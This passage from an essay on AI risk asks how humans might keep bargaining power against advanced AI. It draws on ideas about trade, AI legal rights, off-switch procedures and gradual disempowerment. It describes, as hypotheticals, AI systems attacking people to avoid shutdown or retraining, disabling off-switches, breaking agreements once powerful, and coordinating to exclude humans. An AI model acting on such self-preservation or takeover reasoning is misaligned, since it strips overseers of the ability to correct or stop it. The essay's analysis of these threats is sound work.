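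The essay illustrates the temptation with Factorio, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. The essayist tried to play without harming the native creatures, then found that the only known oil lay beneath one of their colonies. He spent a long time looking for oil elsewhere, while a player without such scruples would have had the colony's oil at once.

Even a tiny grabby lineage could catch up quickly. Suppose it begins with a millionth as much as its rivals and grows 1% faster than they do each day. It catches up after

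ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 days,

or a little under four years. Slight kindness alone would not hold its rivals back by nearly that much, as Christiano argued. The danger comes from lineages that grow faster for other reasons and happen not to care, and from the end of the race, when the Earth may be one of the few things left to take.

AI systems might see this coming and agree to prevent it. The essay accepts that such an agreement would solve the problem if they made it while systems that cared about anything besides growth were still dominant. A year's delay could be too long, because fast digital minds might go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of thought and change in that time.

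Even AI systems that do not care about people would have a reason to join an agreement, because this kind of selection threatens everything except growth. An AI that cared about mathematics or music would lose what it valued, just as everyone else would. But it could protect those things through an agreement that excluded humans.

Robin Hanson, an economist whose ideas the essay draws on, objects that permanent enforcement would take an absurd amount of power and might prevent much worthwhile change. One commenter added that somebody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could not have planned for most of what followed, and that muddling through may be wiser than trying to plan. An authority strong enough to police every AI lineage forever would also be a master over humans in Pettit's sense, and no rival could check it if it stopped caring about people.

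### Trading with AI systems

If kindness is so uncertain, people have good reason to keep what bargaining power they can. One hope is that they will always have something to sell. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) responds to the common claim that a superintelligence would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants.

Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and driving off other insects. Grace estimates that a million of them eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, so both sides would gain if people hired them for $5. People don't, because they have no way to explain the job or the pay to ants. This obstacle will not arise with AI systems, because they can talk to people.

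Grace also notes that it can be worth giving a creature with no skills something in return for getting out of the way. If people could get ants to leave a kitchen by offering them a plate of honey outside, they would often prefer that to killing them. Macaques at a temple in Bali go further, stealing tourists' belongings and returning them for snacks.

This is a good objection to the remark about ants, but it offers only modest protection. An AI would never pay people more to leave than it would cost to remove them, which might be very little, and people would lose their home in the deal. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people, though not necessarily as soon as the systems become powerful. Trade could help people through a dangerous period even if it couldn't sustain them forever.

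### Laws that bind both sides

To make trade more dependable, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed in 2024 giving AI systems economic rights like those of corporations. Corporations can own property, make contracts and go to court (*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, 2025). An AI with its own goals that expects people to switch it off or retrain it has little to lose by attacking them, and people who know this have a reason to attack first. If the two sides could make enforceable deals, both would have something to lose from a fight.

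*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" under which an AI would own its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers it needs to exist. Nobody would be allowed to take these away, much as nobody may take a person's kidney. An obvious objection is that a superintelligence might sign the contract while it was weak and break it once it was strong. The paper answers, in part, that AI systems would want the contract to protect them from each other.

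That is a better reason than gratitude, but AI systems could protect one another under a law that did not cover humans. Hanson offered a reply in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". Workers could easily overpower retired people and take their savings, but they don't, partly because nobody's property would be safe under a law that allowed it. AI systems that relied on the same courts and contracts as humans might likewise be afraid to exclude humans from the law's protection.

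The comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks, because most workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, while no AI system expects to become human. Societies have also often protected insiders' property while robbing outsiders. American settlers, for example, respected each other's deeds to land that their government had taken from Native Americans. Humans would be much safer if their property were so entangled with the AI systems' property that nobody could separate the two cleanly.

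People could give AI systems rights and still keep control of them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and that the law would allow people to switch off an AI with rights if they followed fair procedures. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a person, may suffer no lasting harm from being switched off for a while. Both suggest that a secure legal status could make AI systems more willing to cooperate. An AI that could count on a hearing would have less reason to disable its off-switch in advance.

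An off-switch gives humans direct bargaining power, and a fair procedure for using it might help that power last. But a court order cannot restrain an AI that can ignore the court. These proposals would therefore work best while neither side could be sure of winning. They would also let AI systems accumulate their own wealth, which could end that period sooner.

### Losing leverage without a takeover

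People might lose their bargaining power without any AI attacking them. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states lose that reason to look after people. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result, because each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it.

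Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compared this danger to the "resource curse" in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025). A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them than one funded by taxes on their work. Income from AI could put many more governments in that position. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so the curse is not inevitable, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil.

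Both warnings apply even if AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them. People would then depend on the kindness of a small number of other humans. Those humans might be quite generous, but the animals in the human record also depended on humans.

Drago and Laine want developers to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them, and want countries to strengthen their democracies before the money from AI arrives. Governments could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of judges and soldiers, whose refusal to obey orders has often mattered. A reserved job gives people leverage only if the work would stop without them. A law that merely requires someone to approve whatever the machine decides protects that person's salary but gives them very little leverage.

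Keeping humans essential would also be expensive once machines did the work better. A country that insisted on it would be like the British pig farmers who gave up sow stalls while their competitors kept them. It would probably need its rivals to accept the same limits, and some way to check that they had.
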